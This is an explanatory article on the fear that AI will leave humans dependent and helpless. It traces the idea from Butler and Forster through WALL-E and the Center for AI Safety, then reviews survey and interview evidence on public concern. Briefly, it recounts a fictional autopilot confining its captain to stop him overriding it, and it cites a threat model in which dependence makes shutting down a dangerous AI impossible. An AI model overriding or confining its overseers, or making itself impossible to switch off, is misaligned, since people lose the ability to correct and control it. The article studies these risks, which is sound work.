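# The fear that AI will make humans dependent and helpless, and whether the public sees it as a catastrophe

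## What is the fear that AI will make humans helpless?

The fear that AI will make humans helpless is the worry that people will hand over so much of their work and thinking to machines that they can no longer manage without them. Unlike the fear of killer robots, it doesn't require an attack, because people give up their abilities gradually and mostly willingly when a machine is convenient or costs less than a person. The idea is older than the computer. It appears in novels, philosophy papers, studies of hospitals and the lists of dangers that AI safety organisations publish. Its best-known depiction is probably Pixar's family film *WALL-E* (2008).

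### The humans of WALL-E

Andrew Stanton's film takes place in 2805. Some 700 years earlier, humans left a garbage-covered Earth on giant spaceships. The passengers of one ship, the Axiom, spend their lives in hoverchairs while robots see to their every wish. They are obese and can barely stand, and some are so absorbed in the ship's services that they do not notice their surroundings. The ship has a captain, but an autopilot called AUTO does the steering.

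Then a probe robot brings back a living plant, which means people could live on Earth again. The captain, whom Stanton meant to be unchallenged rather than stupid, wants to go home, but AUTO has a secret order never to return. The chief executive of the company behind the evacuation recorded that order in 2110, when the planet seemed beyond saving. When the captain tries to override it, AUTO confines him to his quarters. AUTO is carrying out an outdated human instruction and has no ambitions of its own.

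The captain tricks AUTO with an image of the plant, gets out of his chair and switches the autopilot off by hand. The ship flies back, the passengers take their first steps on Earth, and humans and robots restore the planet together. After a screening, Stanton had the impression that half the audience expected the passengers to die out soon after landing, and the film gained an animated credits sequence that shows them coping.

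In the film, people have lost their abilities and a machine disobeys them, though either could happen without the other. The people later recover. Someone who says they fear "a WALL-E future" might mean the helplessness, the loss of control, or both, and might or might not expect people to recover.

### Six terms

Writers on this subject use a few words loosely, and an example can help define them. A woman who has always done her own tax return lets an AI system do it one year.

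*Overreliance* means relying on an AI system more than its abilities justify. For example, a woman overrelies on an AI system if she signs the tax return it prepared without reading it, even though it often misreads her freelance expenses. If the system made no mistakes, signing without reading would not be overreliance. Better AI can therefore fix this problem but leave other forms of dependence unchanged or make them worse.

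*Deskilling* means losing a skill, or never learning it, because a machine does the work. For example, a woman who has AI do her taxes for ten years might forget which expenses she can deduct, and her son might never learn. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the concern dates from the late 19th century, when factory machines wiped out specialised knowledge and the jobs that went with it. *Cognitive atrophy* is broader, and means a decline in thinking ability through disuse. It would apply if the woman found it harder to work through any long set of rules, not just tax rules.

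*Dependence* is a state in which a person or society can no longer do something acceptably without AI. For example, someone who relies on AI to do her taxes cannot file if the system goes down in the week of the deadline. Dependence usually follows from deskilling, but she could remember how to do her taxes and still be dependent if the tax office has dropped the paper form or the rules have grown too long for anyone to follow unaided.

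*Enfeeblement* is the same condition in humanity as a whole, which becomes unable to run its own affairs because it has handed them to machines. In that case, even accountants and tax officials cannot work out what anyone owes, legislators cannot design a tax, and people cannot run hospitals or power grids themselves.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. This fear is about influence and involves skill only indirectly. A person may still be excellent at tax work, but if the government gets its revenue from businesses that AI runs, it has less reason to care what that person pays or how they vote.

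People can lose a skill without losing power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in everyday conversations with AI assistants, treats deskilling as disempowering only when the lost skill is essential to seeing one's situation accurately, judging by one's own values or acting on them. By that standard, forgetting how to fill in a form probably isn't disempowering, but forgetting how to tell whether the state is overcharging you arguably is. In the study's framework, an AI can also disempower people whose abilities are fully intact.

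### The steps that the fear assumes

People who hold this fear rarely explain how using AI to help with taxes could lead to the helplessness of the passengers on the Axiom, the spaceship in *WALL-E*. The path has roughly four steps: AI does a task better or more cheaply, people hand the task over, their skills fade or never form, and finally they can't judge the work or take it back.

The first step can happen even if AI is cheaper than people but no better. A system that does a job slightly worse than a person for a hundredth of the price will still get a lot of that work.

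Either comfort or competition can drive the second step. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes a hypothetical, very capable AI that relieves people of the fatigue of making decisions, and suggests that people are all too ready to give up freedom for convenience. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes organisations that voluntarily cede control to AI to keep up with a world that is speeding up. Competition is harder to resist, because a person can turn down a convenience with some effort, but a firm that does so while its rivals accept may not survive. Both considerations came up in a discussion among cancer-care staff recorded in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026). One participant pointed out that AI had made them 15% faster, and another asked, "But what happens when the AI fails and we've forgotten how to think?"

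At the third step, adults lose skills and children never learn them. The effect on children is arguably more serious, since adults can usually relearn what they once knew. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect people in a heavily automated economy to have few incentives to gain knowledge, and those displaced by AI to find it hard to re-enter the economy. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long worried about how AI could go wrong, gave a fuller version of this argument in a 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He estimates that humans have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, and says they did so because society would otherwise have broken down. Grades, prizes and respect for learning grew up around that need. Without it, Russell argues, the culture of learning might decay very quickly unless people act to keep it.

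In the last step, people lose both the knowledge they need to judge the work and the ability to take it back and do it themselves. The cancer-care study has a small example of the first loss. A physicist reported always checking the AI's output and sometimes doubting their own judgement even when they disagreed with it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to disaster, deals with the second. An organisation can keep full legal authority over a system, and physical access to the off switch, and still find it very hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The paper's test is therefore whether people could reverse the handover in practice, not only whether they have the right to.

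None of these steps is inevitable. The same paper lists things that would prevent the last one: independent fallback systems, people who keep their expertise, and rehearsed procedures for switching over. For the third step, *The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which unused abilities fade, and finds that requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of their capability. Once ability nears zero in the model, though, recovery takes far longer than institutions plan for. These results depend on the model's assumed rates of forgetting and practice, so they are more useful for deciding where to intervene than for predicting what will happen.

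Russell would intervene even earlier, when people hand tasks over to machines. He thinks a properly designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, much as parents eventually stop tying their child's shoelaces. This is appealing, but a company selling such a machine would have to compete with companies whose machines don't refuse.

TNW's *A beginner's guide to the AI apocalypse* (2020), a popular article, raises a more general objection from history to the fear of what it jokingly calls "Wall-E syndrome". It starts from the phone numbers that nobody knows by heart any more, but doubts that this leads anywhere terrible. It argues that the car ended the horse-drawn buggy without ending work in transport, and that some people would still know how to read and write if Google Search vanished. The point about reading and writing seems right for basic skills. The comparison with the car is weaker,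 because displaced workers moved on to other work that still needed people, and whether such work will remain with AI is in dispute.

### Three endings

Suppose that all four steps happen. Accounts of the fear then diverge, and at least three endings are in circulation.

In the first ending, which might be called comfortable stagnation, nothing dramatic happens. *When Autonomy Breaks* describes people as "happy slaves" who let an AI choose their dinner, their job, their partner and their vote. They may well be healthier and live longer than anyone today. TNW's article makes the same point more cheerfully, noting that robot overlords could rule without killing anyone. People would lose any real part in deciding how things go, and opinions differ on how bad that is.

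The second ending is collapse. The machines fail, through a fault, war or neglect, and nobody remembers how to do what they did. The cancer clinician's question was about this happening in a single department. If it happened to a whole civilisation, supplies of food, water and medicine would fail, and a great many people would die.

In the third, an AI system or the people who own it take control, and they meet little resistance because the population cannot keep essential services running without them. On its *AI Risk* page, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, gives this dependence as one reason why humans might not be able to switch off a dangerous AI. If people no longer have the skills for the tasks they delegated, shutting the system down could become "not just disruptive, but potentially impossible".

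One of these endings can also lead to another. A society in comfortable stagnation stays comfortable only while the machines keep running and whoever controls them stays benevolent, so it could reach either of the other endings with little warning. In *WALL-E*, humans live in the first ending, come close to the third when AUTO locks up the captain, and then escape both.

### From Forster to the Center for AI Safety

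*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the idea that humans will become dependent on machines to the English writer Samuel Butler, who speculated in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863 that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler first guessed that people might be better off that way, since the machines would need them and treat them kindly. By the time of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he was less sure, and worried that machines would even out human abilities so far that the strong would lose their advantage and the human race would degenerate.

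E. M. Forster, who acknowledged Butler's influence, turned the worry into a story. In "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms where a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, medicine and conversation, and they spend their days exchanging second-hand ideas. The main character, Vashti, is content, but her discontented son, Kuno, builds up his strength until he can climb to the surface, where he finds people living without the Machine. The inhabitants below come to worship the Machine. When the apparatus that repairs it breaks down, nobody knows how to mend it, and the whole system collapses and kills them, leaving only the people on the surface to start again.

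*The Machine Stops (8)*, from HiLobrow's online reprint of Forster's story, describes people tending the Machine with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". The better a man knew his own duties, the less he understood his neighbour's, until nobody understood the Machine as a whole. Some people still worked and could be good at a small part of the job, even as humanity lost the ability to do the whole job. A test of individual skills might never detect this kind of enfeeblement.

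Later writers varied the ending. In John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), which Taylor and Dorin also discuss, a thinking machine takes care of a people's every need. When it sees them degenerate and start to treat it as a god, it leaves the planet so that they can learn to live independently again, which is the same idea as Russell's shoelace principle 85 years later.

Russell recommends Forster's story as a good exploration of the problem. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he called the future it depicts a disaster and named nuclear war and climate change as other disasters. Two years later, in June 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika listed enfeeblement among eight speculative hazards from AI. They described it as humanity losing the ability to govern itself and becoming completely dependent on machines, and gave *WALL-E* as the illustration.

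That description soon reached a much larger audience. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which in May 2023 published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic supported it. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* reported that the Center's website described several disaster scenarios, including AI weapons, misinformation, concentrated power and enfeeblement. A second BBC article, *AI threats*, quoted the Center's definition of enfeeblement, in which humanity "becomes completely dependent on machines", as in the film. The BBC's writer thought that asking whether this could happen to the entire species was speculation. Stephanie Hare, an AI ethics researcher, told the BBC that a more immediate form of dependency already existed, in which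 an AI refuses someone a mortgage or parole and nobody can fully explain why.

The Center's list, which accompanies a warning about extinction, includes the passengers in *WALL-E*, although they are all alive. They can be included because Hendrycks and Mazeika count as existential any risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, which people can lose without dying. But by that definition the loss must be permanent, and in the film it isn't. The humans get up and go home, so the Center's example, taken literally, describes a long decline that people reversed.

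The Center still warns of enfeeblement on its *AI Risk* page, but it no longer mentions the film and says that competition between companies could cause the problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a long survey of AI dangers, lists enfeeblement among the systemic risks that accumulate, along with mass unemployment and the erosion of shared knowledge.

### Two ways of asking people

Researchers use interviews and surveys to find out whether the public shares this fear, and the form of the question has a large effect on the answer. In response to an open-ended question, people answer in their own words, and researchers then sort the responses into categories. In response to a closed question, people choose one or more answers from a list the researchers wrote.

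In open-ended answers collected for *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults perceive AI dependence, one respondent wrote of others "turning to AI chatbots as a crutch", and another admitted to asking AI for help before thinking about the solution. The researchers drew on remarks like these for a theme they called atrophy. Because the study was about dependence from the start, it cannot show how many people would have raised the subject unprompted.

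Percentages from open-ended and closed questions are not comparable. When people are asked an open-ended question about what worries them about AI, they mention the one or two things that come to mind first, so someone who writes only about jobs may be just as worried about losing skills. A closed list reminds people of dangers they hadn't been thinking about, and ticking a box takes little effort. The same worry could therefore be named by 10% of the public on an open-ended question and ticked by 50% on a closed one, even if both surveys were done correctly.

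Some answers are hard to classify because they could express more than one fear. A respondent who writes only "we'll end up like WALL-E" may be thinking of the film's humans, who cannot stand up, or of the machine that locks the captain in his room. A researcher has to decide whether to classify the answer as lost abilities, loss of control, or both, and usually can't ask the respondent what they meant.

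## How do people describe this future in interviews?

Interviews are useful for learning what people picture when they imagine helpless humans, whom they have in mind, and who they think is at fault. A researcher can ask what someone means, and the person can raise a worry that nobody would have thought to list. Interviews are a poor guide to how common a fear is, because the people who agree to them are rarely typical.

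### Sixty students in Budapest

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They held half the interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025. They asked the students to imagine a bad and a good long-term future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what they expected to happen. People may vividly describe a bad future without believing it will happen, and most studies can't show whether they believe it.

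One young woman in the second round described a future in which robots and AI do everything and people are no longer useful. She said people need to feel that they are doing something, and not be "sitting at home all day like in WALL-E". She worried that they would have nothing to do, which would be just as true if they stayed competent. This differs slightly from the worry on the Center for AI Safety's list. She didn't say that people would have forgotten how to run the world, or that a machine would stop them if they tried.

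Most students described something more violent. Many thought first of *Terminator*, and others named *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. They talked about uprisings, machine dictatorships, alienation, and people no longer being needed. Vicsek and Pinter don't count how many students described helplessness, so the remark about *WALL-E* shows that people can draw on the film to picture this future, but not how often they do.

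Fifty of the 60 students referred to science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. About a third of the students used a film title as shorthand. One, for example, answered the question about a bad future with "Like the Matrix!" These students assumed that the interviewer knew the film and would picture the same thing, which may not be true of *WALL-E*.

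The students generally thought that highly negative futures were only partly feasible and placed them 100 to 200 years away. The typical view was that science fiction greatly exaggerates something true, though six students called it entirely unrealistic and two thought it highly realistic. The researchers worry that people have little reason to act on a danger they place so far off, and that people may dismiss a real problem because it resembles a film plot. Such dismissal seems especially likely for the fear that AI will make humans helpless, because its best-known illustration is a family cartoon.

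The students found the good futures harder to describe. Ease was by far the most common theme in them, particularly in the first round. One student wanted a house where everything runs by itself, like a robot vacuum cleaner. Another would hand over the washing-up, cooking and cleaning. A third imagined an almost idyllic coexistence with robots that "are there to serve and help us". Students commonly thought moderate versions of this were achievable.

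But robots also do the chores and see to everyone's comfort on the Axiom, the ship in *WALL-E*. The hopeful picture differs in its people, who still have things they want to do and are still able to do them.

The students' timetable therefore seems odd, because if ease is achievable fairly soon and leads to helplessness, helplessness shouldn't take another 200 years. But their estimate covered dark futures in general, which mostly involved conscious machines, uprisings or the collapse of civilisation. They might have put a *WALL-E* future much closer if asked about it separately.

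Sixty students in one capital city can't represent the public. Vicsek and Pinter point out that young and educated people may be less afraid of AI than others, and that this generation has probably seen more dystopian stories than older generations. Asking about AI and robots together may also have led students to think of films, which are full of robots. But students mentioned no specifically Hungarian science fiction, so students elsewhere who grew up with the same Hollywood films might well answer similarly. In the second round, students relied less on films and more on their own experience with tools like ChatGPT, and they focused more on misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions.

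### Eighty thousand users of Claude

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published *What 81,000 people want from AI* in March 2026. For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

The interviewer was a version of Claude, which asked a fixed set of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Anthropic had first tested it on 1,250 professionals. One participant in the later study posted a transcript as *Interview with Claude* (2025), which opens with a notice that the interviewer is an AI and that the conversation will take 10 to 15 minutes.

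The interviewer asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step in that direction. The interviewer then asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Because that question doesn't mention dependence or lost skills, the answers give a rough idea of how readily people think of them. Claude-based classifiers labelled each interview with every concern they detected. People raised 2.3 concerns on average, and about 11% raised none.

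The picture from *WALL-E* is spread over at least five of the 13 main labels:

| Label | Share of people | What the label covers | Nearest thing in *WALL-E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and agency | 21.9% | AI that decides without oversight, people who become passive, forced use of AI | Robots see to everything and people let them |
| Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% | Lost skills, intellectual passivity, students who bypass learning | Passengers who can't manage without the ship |
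| Meaning and creativity | 11.7% | AI that replaces people's purpose or creative work | Passengers with nothing to do |
| Wellbeing and dependency | 11.2% | Isolation, compulsive use, a preference for AI companions | Passengers too absorbed to look around |
| Existential risk | 6.7% | AI that is uncontrollable, superintelligent or misaligned, and extinction | AUTO locks up the captain |

These shares add up to 67.8%, but the share of people with at least one of the five labels could be lower, because one person can have several. Someone who said that AI will make everyone passive, stupid and lonely could be counted three times. Even a single sentence about passivity could get two labels, since passivity appears under both autonomy and cognitive atrophy. The share with at least one label must be between 21.9%, if everyone with any of the other four also had the autonomy label, and 67.8%, if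 nobody had more than one. The share who fear helplessness could be below 21.9%, because the autonomy label also covers people who only resent having to use AI.

The two most common worries were more practical ones, that AI is unreliable (26.7%) and that it will harm jobs and the economy (22.3%). Cognitive atrophy came fourth of the 13 worries, and existential risk came last (6.7%). The 6.7% doesn't measure how many people think helplessness would be a catastrophe, because someone who dreads a comfortable, useless humanity but doesn't mention rogue machines or extinction would probably have been counted under another label.

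These shares are lower than the 56% of Americans who said in a survey by Anthropic (2026) that they feared cognitive dependency, as expected with an open-ended question. However, that survey reached the general public and not just the company's customers.

Many of the people Anthropic quotes on this subject were talking about themselves. A lawyer in Israel who saves time by having AI review contracts feared losing the ability to read without it. A heavy user in the United States reported thinking less than before and struggling to put ideas into words. Someone in South Korea had got excellent grades by memorising AI's answers and reproached themselves for it. A student in Japan felt that Claude was the one "drawing the line", and added that even this remark didn't feel like their own opinion. The student's worry goes beyond lost skill, because people who can't tell which opinions are their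 own would have trouble noticing that anything was wrong.

In East Asia, 18% of people raised cognitive atrophy and 13% raised loss of meaning, both slightly above the global figures. Fewer people there worried about governance or surveillance than in any other region.

### Who has seen it happen

Anthropic also looked at whether people were speaking from experience. In a search of whole interviews, 17% of people discussed cognitive atrophy as a harm, and 46% of those, or about 8% of everyone interviewed, had seen it first-hand. First-hand experience included seeing it in other people but not hearing about it in the news, so a mother who had noticed it in her son would count in the same way as someone who could no longer write an email unaided.

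The figure varied widely by occupation. Among educators, 24% had seen cognitive atrophy, compared with 19% of academics, 16% of students and 4% of tradespeople. The company presumes that the educators were describing their students. If so, the 24% is weak evidence of how many students are affected, because a teacher may see a hundred students a week and need to notice the problem in only a few to report it. The 16% among students is perhaps more worrying, since students have less reason to report it.

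Tradespeople were also among the most enthusiastic about using AI to learn, and 45% of them had already benefited, a higher share than any group except students. Anthropic suggests that AI helps most when people learn because they want to, and that it more often becomes a shortcut in schools and universities. Another possible explanation is that an electrician who asks a chatbot about wiring regulations still has to wire the house, so AI hasn't taken over the skill the electrician would notice losing.

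The people who worried were often the same people who benefited. The company compared five pairs of benefits and harms, including learning and cognitive atrophy, and found that the benefit and harm in a pair appeared in the same interview 1.6 to 3 times as often as the baseline rate. The link was strongest for emotional support, where people who valued it were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. They worried more about the consequences of getting what they wanted than about not getting it.

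The order of the questions may account for some of this. The interviewer asked people for a hope and then for something that would run against it, which encourages them to name a matching fear. Anthropic replies that the link should then have been about equally strong for all five pairs, and it wasn't. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because some fears are easier to derive from a hope than others. For example, "I might need it too much" follows easily from "AI comforts me".

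As in Budapest, some of the hopes closely resemble the fear. An entrepreneur in Honduras looked forward to "relaxing while my AI gets the work done". A freelancer in Japan wanted to spend less brain power on clients' problems and have time to read more books. That could still lead to the helplessness seen on the Axiom if the freelancer doesn't use the time to read.

All the interviewees were using Claude at the time and had found it useful enough to keep using. People who had given up AI because it seemed to be making them stupid were unlikely to be interviewed. That probably lowers the figures for cognitive atrophy, although regular users also have more chance to notice the problem than people who have never tried a chatbot.

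### What Americans wanted to tell AI companies

The polling company YouGov also used an AI interviewer, but opened with a very different question. In the second half of April 2026, it asked 1,184 American adults what they would say if they could speak directly to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. Each conversation had at most 12 questions, and an AI system helped sort the results into 13 themes. The participants had chosen to chat with an AI interviewer, and YouGov warns that they don't represent the country.

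Two of the themes seem likely to include the *WALL-E* fear. In one, "human roles and primacy", people insisted that humans should keep the final say, especially in medicine, education, war and decisions that change lives. A man aged 25 to 34 argued that a tool extends what people can do and leaves the judgement to them, while a replacement can remove accountability and the values that people bring to a decision. These concerns are mostly about who decides, and the theme's description doesn't cover whether the people deciding would still understand what they were approving.

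Of the people interviewed, 20% raised "long term existential risk", a theme that covers AI escaping or undermining human control, shifting the balance of power, becoming a weapon or doing enormous harm in some other way. YouGov scored the sentiment at 2.5 out of 10, the lowest for any theme. People who raised the subject returned to it nearly six times each on average. One man over 55 thought that AI might affect society more than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined, an alarming comparison that doesn't specify what he thought would happen.

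Concern about overreliance and reduced competence falls under a separate theme, "social impact and capabilities", which also covers AI companionship, mental health and face-to-face contact. People engaged strongly with that theme, at 7.7 out of 10, but most of those who were critical worried about AI replacing human relationships.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that Americans regard overreliance as a social problem and not as a threat to humanity. An AI system wrote the descriptions of the themes, and another system might have put a remark about people who can't survive without machines under existential risk. Nor can YouGov's 20% be compared directly with the 6.7% from Claude users to conclude that Americans are three times as worried about existential risk. People probably raise larger subjects when they can address the heads of AI companies than when they are asked what would spoil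 their own hopes.

### When nobody asks about dependence

Several smaller studies found the same worry, though it wasn't their main question. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. The researchers, most of them at Google or the research firm Gemic, collected video diaries in 2025 and then spent about two hours with each person at home or at work. They asked about daily life, goals, limits on AI use and how AI might affect society.

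Most interviewees felt that AI had made them more capable, but many were still afraid of becoming dependent on it. An American whom the researchers call Travis caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum, and told himself to do it in his head because he was "getting dumb". Valerie, in Singapore, used the time AI saved her to take two-hour lunches with colleagues, but thought AI could become "too convenient" and make it harder to improve herself. Uli, a German who turned to chatbots for emotional support after a medical diagnosis, thought he might get stuck on them and "drift away completely".

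Even so, Beacock and colleagues report that people thought the benefits outweighed the risks for now and didn't plan to change their habits. This fits the idea that people give up their abilities willingly and gradually, and it suggests that knowing about the risk doesn't protect them much. But the study lasted only a few months and included only daily users, so it would have missed people who had stopped using AI because they were worried.

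Some interviewees also described a helplessness that had nothing to do with their own skills. People who felt stronger in their own lives rarely felt any more able to influence governments, the job market or AI itself. Elsa, a German actor and writer, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society and said that she couldn't stop it.

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected fears from a broader group of 330 people who matched the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and political views. The fear of fewer jobs came up 144 times, uncontrollable AI 49 times, a decline in inventive thinking 42 times and overreliance 20 times. Together, the fears about thinking and overreliance received 62 mentions, more than uncontrollable AI but less than half as many as jobs. Pew Research Center (2025) also asked Americans to describe AI's risks in their own words, in a much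 larger survey of 5,023 adults.

*Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) describes British workshops on the future of education where this worry also came up. Learners and educators liked the idea of personalised AI tutors, but warned against a future in which learners become dependent on AI and lose their autonomy.

### Laziness, speed and schools

People give different reasons for their own dependence on AI than for other people's. The clearest evidence comes from *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, which asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 directly about dependence on chatbots. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent, and many others described someone they knew who was.

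People who called themselves dependent often mentioned time and pressure. One programmer, who had gone from writing code to reviewing what AI wrote, said that people are now expected to move faster, so spending hours on a problem without AI brings little return. Another respondent used a chatbot for schoolwork to "just get it over with". Observers were harsher, and one described dependent people as "making no effort to learn, grow, or think independently".

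People commonly blame circumstances for their own failings and character for other people's, so the contrast isn't surprising. It also wasn't absolute, since some dependent users also blamed themselves for turning to AI too quickly, and the researchers found the same broad themes in both groups.

In *Student Perspectives on the Benefits and Risks of AI in Education* (2025), respondents also worried that AI could "encourage laziness" and that students would use it as a crutch and trust its answers without question. Dagmar, a lawyer in the study by Beacock and colleagues, feared that other people would think her lazy for using AI. If that embarrassment is common, people may understate how much they rely on AI when a human interviews them in person.

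In *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026), a study of engineering students in India, the students whose teaching had left the widest gaps were among those who said they depended on AI most. Many turned to AI first for any task, however small. They had learned to use it by trial and error, from friends and during internships, rather than from their universities. One felt they were losing the ability to "just sit down and think", and others said they had lost skills, including mental or written calculation, typing, and writing an email or a database query. One participant said there would be no job for them without AI.

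Not everyone in that study agreed. One student argued that handing over routine work lets students work at a higher level without losing anything, and another felt more knowledgeable after debugging code with AI. Both could be right about themselves, but a student who never learned to work without AI has no earlier ability to compare with and might not notice what is missing.

Most of the speakers who worry about losing skills describe AI as a convenience that they, or others, are too weak or too busy to resist. Companies get less of the blame than one might expect, given how heavily they feature in YouGov's interviews. The opening question was about companies, and 32% of people discussed corporate responsibility. One woman wanted AI's owners to have no part in writing the rules because she didn't trust them to put profit aside. But the corporate responsibility theme is about motives, honesty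 and safety, and its description includes no accusation that companies make people dependent on purpose.

### Myself, my students and everyone else

People usually describe small, specific losses in themselves, such as trouble doing a sum, writing an email or finding the words for an idea, and they can often say when they noticed the change. The losses they describe in the young are larger, and they are usually watching from outside, like the educators who had seen cognitive atrophy. Similarly, a respondent in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* knew someone who had asked a chatbot to plan their children's day, including when to get up and go to bed. The respondent saw this as a sign that the parent was struggling.

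When the students in Budapest talked about humanity as a whole, they borrowed a scene of people becoming useless from a film and set it in a distant century, because they had not seen it happen themselves. Anthropic found a similar pattern in its own interviews. People were more likely to speak from experience about personal, immediate effects and to speculate about long-term or system-wide ones.

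A person who can't write a database query without help is far less helpless than a passenger who can't stand up, and few of the people quoted in these studies explain how one condition would lead to the other. The lawyer in Israel came closest. After wondering about losing the ability to read alone, the lawyer added that thinking had been "the last frontier", and seemed to mean that people would have no other skill to fall back on once machines took over thinking.

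## How common is the fear in surveys, and does it come from experience?

About half of Americans express this fear when pollsters name it and ask how worried they are. About one adult in seven mentions a loss of human abilities or connections when asked to explain in their own words why AI is risky. Most people who are worried also think they could manage without AI tomorrow, so they may be afraid of something they haven't experienced, or afraid for other people.

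### A British survey from before ChatGPT

*Scary Robots*, a survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal published in 2019, presented eight common stories about AI to a representative sample of 1,078 people in the UK. The stories were four hopes, each paired with a fear that might grow out of it. AI might let people live forever, or make them more machine than human. It might be the perfect friend, or such good company that people prefer it to each other. It might strengthen the army, or become more powerful than humans. The fourth pair, which the researchers call ease and obsolescence, is closest to *WALL-E*. AI might make daily life easier by doing more tasks, or make people "over reliant on machines" and replace them in jobs, relationships and socialising.

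Participants saw the eight stories separately and in random order, so they had no hint that the ease and obsolescence stories were a pair. The table shows their answers about those two stories and about computers becoming more powerful than humans.

| | Ease | Obsolescence | Computers more powerful than humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of it | 53% | 55% | 44% |
| Concerned | 13% | 51% | 45% |
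| Excited | 29% | 8% | 7% |
| Thought it likely | 48% | 35% | 30% |
| Thought it unlikely | 5% | 12% | 16% |

Every row except the first counts only people who chose one of the three most extreme scores at one end of a ten-point scale, so the 51% who were concerned about obsolescence were more than slightly uneasy. Obsolescence was the best known of the eight stories, and it tied with the fear of preferring AI's company as the most worrying. Between 33% and 40% of each age group expected obsolescence to affect them in their lifetime, while 20% to 23% expected the same of computers becoming more powerful than humans. The students in Budapest put dark futures in general a century or two away, but the British answers suggest that people expect reliance on machines much sooner than a machine takeover.

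People knew the hopeful and fearful stories about equally well, and even the hopeful ones aroused mixed feelings. Cave and colleagues take both findings as a sign that many people see each hope and its matching fear as versions of the same scenario. The responses about a perfect friend fit that idea well, since 30% were concerned and only 11% excited, although the question described nothing bad. The responses about an easier life fit it less well, because if most people had thought that ease leads to overreliance, more than 13% should have worried about it.

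The researchers admit that the wording was flawed, because they meant obsolescence to be mainly about work, but the sentence also mentioned relationships and socialising, which they had meant to cover under another fear. The sentence also joins two claims, that people will rely too much on machines and that machines will replace them. Someone who feared for their job but had never thought about overreliance could still have chosen "concerned". The 51% therefore includes people with different worries, and the share who feared overreliance itself could be much smaller.

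### Half of adults, or one in seven

Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked about lost abilities much more directly in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. In June 2025 they asked 5,023 American adults, in a closed question, how concerned they were for society that "people's ability to do things on their own will get worse" because of AI. Fifty-one per cent were highly concerned (24% extremely and 27% very), 31% were somewhat concerned, and 11% were not too concerned or not concerned at all. By comparison, 21% were highly concerned that people would miss chances to improve their lives because they were too reluctant to use AI.

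In the same survey, 57% of people rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew Research Center (2025) asked a random half of that group an open-ended question about their main reason, sorted the answers into categories, and published the full list. The table shows the larger categories, with a second column that converts each figure into a share of all adults.

| Main reason for rating AI's risks as high | Share of those asked | Approximate share of all adults |
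|---|---|---|
| Erodes human abilities and connections | 27% | 15% |
| *of which: makes people too dependent, lazy or less thoughtful* | 22% | 13% |
| Makes information less accurate | 18% | 10% |
| Humans may not control AI | 17% | 10% |
| People will use AI for bad purposes | 11% | 6% |
| Job loss | 9% | 5% |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% | 5% |
| Safety, privacy and cybersecurity | 5% | 3% |
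| No answer | 16% | 9% |

Only the 57% of adults who rated the risks as high could be asked the question, so the 27% who mentioned abilities and connections represent about 15% of all adults. Most of the answers in that category express the fear of helplessness itself. The rest are about education and art, becoming less human, losing touch with one another and losing creativity.

The fear was more common on the closed question (51%) than on the open-ended one (15%) partly because, as noted earlier, a closed question reminds people of a danger they hadn't been thinking about. The open-ended question also went only to people who rated AI's risks as high. The other 43% of adults couldn't give a reason, though many of them may have been very concerned about lost abilities when asked about that alone. The open-ended question also asked for the *main* reason, so someone who thinks misinformation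 is the worst danger and dependence the second worst would probably count towards the 51% but not the 15%. Finally, 16% of the people asked the open-ended question wrote nothing, and leaving them out would raise the 27% to 32%.

The two figures therefore measure different things. About half of American adults think lost ability is a serious problem when someone raises it, and about 15% both see AI as a high risk and give this kind of loss as a main reason. The second figure is smaller but in some ways more impressive, because no other category came close to it.

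This fear was also the most common answer when the researchers asked 421 people why they thought AI's *benefits* were low. Of these, 27% said that AI makes people too dependent, lazy or less thoughtful. They seem to see lost ability as a reason to doubt that AI helps at all, as well as a side effect of its help.

Many of the written answers that Kennedy and colleagues quote are about other people. A woman in her thirties thought much of humanity tends to take "the path of least resistance", and that overcoming obstacles forms character. A teacher in her forties wanted adults who remember a world without AI to pass on curiosity and problem-solving to children, who might otherwise never feel "the struggle of what real learning is".

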